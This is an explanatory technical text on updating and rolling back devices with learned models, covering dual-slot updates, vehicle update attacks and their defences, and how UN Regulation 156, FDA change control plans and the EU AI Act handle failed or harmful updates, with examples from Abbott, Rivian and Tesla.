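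A pacemaker has to keep working while its software is updated. In August 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced new software for about 465,000 Abbott pacemakers, to fix a security flaw that could have let someone nearby reprogram them. Patients had to visit a clinic for the update, which took about three minutes. During that time the device paced the heart at a fixed 67 beats per minute.

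Based on its earlier updates, Abbott expected 0.161% of devices to return to the old software because the update was incomplete, 0.023% to lose their settings and 0.003% to stop working altogether. If every patient had taken the update, these failures would have affected about 750, 107 and 14 devices, respectively. These pacemakers had no learned model, but the figures show that even a closely supervised update sometimes fails.

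### Updating with two slots

Many devices have two storage areas, or slots, each large enough for a complete version of the software and its model. A small record, the boot pointer, tells the device which slot to start from. Suppose the working version is in slot A:

1. The device keeps running from A while it writes the new version to B.
2. It checks B against a hash and against a digital signature that only the manufacturer can produce.
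3. It switches the boot pointer to B and marks B as on trial, with three attempts allowed, for example.
4. It restarts. The boot loader, a small program that starts everything else, subtracts one attempt and then starts B.
5. The new version tests itself.
6. If the tests pass, the device marks B as confirmed. If they fail, it switches the pointer back to A and restarts.

An interruption has a different effect at each step:

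| Moment of the interruption | Result |
|---|---|
| Writing B | A still works, and the device resumes or repeats the download |
| Checking B | A still works, and the device repeats the check |
| Switching the pointer | The device starts from A or B, and both are complete |
| Starting or testing B | The device tries B again, and returns to A when the attempts run out |
| Confirming B | B stays, or the device tests it again |
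| Switching back to A | A starts, or B fails its tests again and the device repeats the switch |

The third row holds only if the pointer changes atomically. The device can ensure this by keeping two copies of the record, each with a sequence number and a checksum, and overwriting only the older one. If the power fails during the write, that copy fails its checksum and the boot loader uses the other. The device also needs a watchdog, a timer that forces a restart unless the running software keeps resetting it. Without one, a version that froze during its tests would not restart, so it would never use up its attempts.

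The second slot doubles the storage the model needs. A model with 7 billion weights in a 4-bit format takes 3.5 GB, so the device needs 7 GB for two versions. It loads only one version at a time, so it doesn't need twice the working memory. However, it has to restart to change versions and can't operate during the restart. Small controllers may have no room for a second slot.

Some designers give the program and the model separate pairs of slots so they can replace one without the other. Two programs and two models can then run in four combinations, and the manufacturer may have tested only two of them. Data stored outside the slots can also prevent a return to A. If the new version converts the camera calibration to a new format, the old version may not be able to read it, so the device should keep the original calibration until it confirms B.

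### Why a clean start is not enough

Ordinary software with a serious fault often crashes or reports an error when it starts, but a model with damaged weights usually starts normally because the arithmetic works with any numbers. For example, SkyRL's swapped matrices, described earlier, caused no error.

A better test adapts the fixed-prompt check for hosted models by replacing the prompts with stored sensor recordings. Like that check, it confirms only that the device loaded the intended weights correctly. The manufacturer still has to test for forgetting before release, using far more data than a car can store.

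A device with enough computing power can also run the new model in the background while the old one stays in control, and report where their decisions differ. This reveals problems on real roads at little risk. But the new model's decisions are never carried out, so the test can't show their effects. If the new model would have braked a second earlier, for instance, the test doesn't show how the car behind would have reacted.

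### UN Regulation No. 156

The regulation took effect in January 2021 and covers cars, buses, lorries, trailers and tractors that can receive updates. In the EU it has applied to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024, according to the software company itemis. The regulation doesn't mention learned models, but it defines software as the digital data and instructions in an electronic control system, which should include a model's weights.

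If an over-the-air (wireless) update fails or stops partway, the vehicle must be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state. The manufacturer can choose either, so the regulation does not require a second slot. The vehicle must also have enough power to finish the update and to recover if it fails. If installation takes 20 minutes and restoring the old version takes another 10, the vehicle should have enough power for at least 30 minutes before the update starts.

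If installing an update while driving might be unsafe, the manufacturer must show how it will stop people from driving the vehicle until the installation ends. If the update needs skilled work afterwards, such as recalibrating a sensor, it can go ahead only with a qualified person present or in control. The manufacturer must also be able to tell the user whether the update succeeded.

Before release, the manufacturer must also check the update against the last known hardware and software of every target vehicle and identify other systems that depend on the updated one. It must record each version with its hashes or checksums and confirm that the update passed verification and validation. The regulation sets no minimum standard for a model's performance, though other regulations set requirements for particular functions, such as emergency braking.

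An approval authority, usually a national agency, inspects the manufacturer's update process and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. When a change affects the approved vehicle type, the authority can accept it under the existing approval or ask for another test report. The manufacturer first judges whether an update needs the authority's attention. Under Diario Oficial de la Unión Europea's *Reglamento n.o 156 de las Naciones Unidas* (2021), the EU's official Spanish text, the authority periodically reviews all or a sample of these decisions, especially decisions not to report an update.

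According to a 2026 entry on GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks vehicle rules, Germany reported that assessment and enforcement were harder in one case because one authority had certified the manufacturer's update process and another had approved the vehicle. Germany proposed that the same authority should do both. The UK objected that this would have large consequences for manufacturers that work with several authorities.

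The restoration clause also covers only updates that fail or stop partway. If a new model installs correctly but makes the vehicle brake too late, the clause does not require the vehicle to be able to return to the previous version. General safety and recall law still applies, but by then the previous version may no longer be on the vehicle.

ISO 24089, an international standard for road-vehicle software updates, gives manufacturers more detailed guidance. The UK Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating* calls it the closest applicable standard. A proposed, non-mandatory guide to Regulation 156, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2026), also refers to it.

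A separate regulation for automated driving may fill part of the gap on performance. UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers will need audited safety management throughout the driving system's life. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the drafts rely more on monitoring in use and on a safety case, which is a structured argument that the system is safe. The United Nations received the draft on 28 July 2026, and governments had six months from its notification to object, so it could not be adopted before late January 2027 (United Nations, 2026).

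### Cars with incompatible parts

A modern car contains dozens of small computers, called electronic control units (ECUs), and an update often has to change several together. Uptane, an open standard for secure vehicle updates, calls the files for one such update a bundle. Suppose a new camera model sends distances in centimetres instead of metres, and the same bundle updates the brake controller to expect centimetres. If only the camera's update installs, the brake controller will treat an obstacle 20 metres away as if it were 2,000 metres away.

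In a partial-bundle attack, an attacker blocks the files for some ECUs, which then keep their old software. In a mixed-bundle attack, the attacker shows different bundles to different ECUs at the same time. The camera might install its part of bundle 6 while the brake controller installs its part of bundle 5. Every file is genuine, so each ECU's signature check succeeds. A lost connection can produce the same mixture as a partial-bundle attack. A vehicle with mixed versions resembles a mixed fleet, except that its mismatched parts depend on each other from moment to moment.

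Uptane's main defence is a signed list of the files that the whole vehicle should install. A more capable ECU, the primary, downloads the list and sends the same copy to all the others, which makes it harder for an attacker to give them different bundles. Each ECU also reports the version it is running, so the manufacturer can spot one that missed an update. Extra storage lets an ECU recover if an attacker overwrites its software with bad data.

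Weaker ECUs get less protection. Some can check only one signature, and Uptane's guidance acknowledges that they have no fully secure way to stop trusting a stolen signing key. The manufacturer has to install new software on them to replace their most important security records.

None of this makes a bundle atomic, which Uptane's deployment guide treats as a separate option. A common method is two-phase commit. The primary first asks every ECU to download and check its file without using it. If all of them report that they are ready, the primary tells them to switch. If one fails or does not answer, they all keep the old version. An ECU can still fail after the order to switch, so each one needs to keep its old software until all the others have started correctly.

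### Protection against old versions

A device that can return to an old version is vulnerable to a rollback attack. Suppose version 8 closes a security hole in version 7. An attacker may try to reinstall version 7 to exploit the hole, and a signature check won't prevent this because the manufacturer signed version 7. Many devices therefore store a minimum version number that can only increase in protected memory, and refuse any version below it.

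That protection also blocks a legitimate rollback. If the device raises its minimum to 8 and the new model then proves dangerous, the owner can't go back to 7. The conflict is hard to remove completely, but manufacturers can reduce it in several ways:

- The device can raise the minimum only after it has confirmed the new version. An attacker who can cut the power during the trial may then be able to keep the old version in place.
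- The manufacturer can give each release a separate security number and raise it only when a release closes a serious hole. If versions 7 and 8 both have security number 3, the device can move freely between them. Once it has confirmed version 9, with security number 4, it can't go back to either.
- The manufacturer can put the old model into a new release. Version 10 could combine the weights from version 8 with the security repair from version 9, provided the two work together.

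The last option suits learned models well, because security holes are usually in the code and forgetting is in the weights. It still needs testing and a new signature, so it takes longer than switching slots. Preparing and testing that combination before version 9 is released would save most of that time.

The pacemaker update shows why some risk may be acceptable. A device that reloaded its old software had the same security flaw as before, but it kept pacing the heart, and the clinic could try the update again.

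### The FDA's change control plans

In the United States, a manufacturer generally needs a new FDA decision before it makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. For a device with a learned model, every retraining could require one. Since December 2022 the law has let the FDA approve a set of future changes in advance, in a predetermined change control plan. The agency finalized its guidance on such plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. It recommends that a plan contain:

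- a description of each planned change, including whether it will happen automatically and whether every device will get the same version
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing against stated pass marks, and delivering the update
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others.

All changes must stay within the device's intended use. The protocol should commit the manufacturer to recording any test failure and not releasing a change that fails. Departing from the plan generally requires a new submission.

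The tests protect patients only if the manufacturer compares each update with the right version. If each update is allowed to detect up to one percentage point fewer cases of a disease than the version before it, the device could be ten points worse after ten updates without ever failing a test. Also comparing every update with the originally authorized version prevents this. Reusing the same test patients is also risky, because the manufacturer may gradually select changes that happen to suit those patients.

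The guidance covers failures before release more fully than those that appear afterwards. A plan should describe how the manufacturer will monitor its devices and inform users, but the FDA does not prescribe two slots or any other means of restoring the old model.

In February 2020, the FDA authorized Caption Health's Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff without specialist training take ultrasound images of the heart. The authorization included a plan for future changes, almost three years before Congress wrote such plans into law.

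### Modified systems under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act uses a similar idea. Before selling a high-risk AI system, the provider must show that the system meets the law's requirements, in a procedure called a conformity assessment. The provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, which is a change that was not foreseen in the first assessment and that affects either compliance with those requirements or the system's intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider specified in the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications.

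The Act does not require providers to keep an old version ready. It lists backup and fail-safe plans among the ways to make a system robust, and it requires that human supervisors be able, where appropriate, to halt the system in a safe state. A provider that has reason to think its system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. An organization using a system that presents a serious risk must suspend its use.

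These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The Act as adopted in 2024 mostly excludes cars because the EU plans to write equivalent requirements into its vehicle law.

The three regimes compare as follows:

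| | UN Regulation No. 156 | FDA change control plan | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the old version be recoverable? | After a failed or interrupted wireless update, unless the vehicle can enter a safe state instead | No general duty | No general duty |
| Must someone retest performance? | The manufacturer must validate the update, and the authority may ask for another test report | Yes, against the pass marks in the plan | Yes, after a substantial modification |
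| Who decides to revert? | Not specified, though the vehicle may restore itself automatically | Normally the manufacturer, though the FDA can order a recall | The provider chooses the correction, and authorities can order one |

The rules on vehicles cover interrupted updates in most detail, and the rules on medical devices and AI deal mainly with whether a change is good enough to release. A manufacturer could comply with all three sets of rules and still have no quick way to undo a completed update that makes its model worse.

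### Two harmful vehicle updates

In November 2023 the carmaker Rivian sent some customers the wrong version of an update, with the wrong security certificates. The screens in those cars stopped working, but most other systems still ran. Rivian stopped the release. The failure did not involve a learned model. Testing the exact files meant for customers on a few cars first would probably have caught the mistake.

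A Tesla update in October 2021 involved learned models. The company sent volunteers a new test version of its driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving Beta 10.3. Some drivers got false collision warnings, and some cars braked unexpectedly. Tesla's recall report to the US road-safety regulator, number 21V-846, covers 11,704 vehicles. The company returned drivers to an earlier version within about a day and then released a repaired one. It knew of no crashes or injuries.

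According to that report, the fault was in the communication between two of the car's chips, not in the weights. The chips could lose contact after the car woke from a standby mode. The neural networks that process video on one of them then ran less consistently, and the system misjudged the speed of other vehicles. The car could easily have passed a self-test right after installation, because the fault appeared only after standby and with other vehicles nearby.
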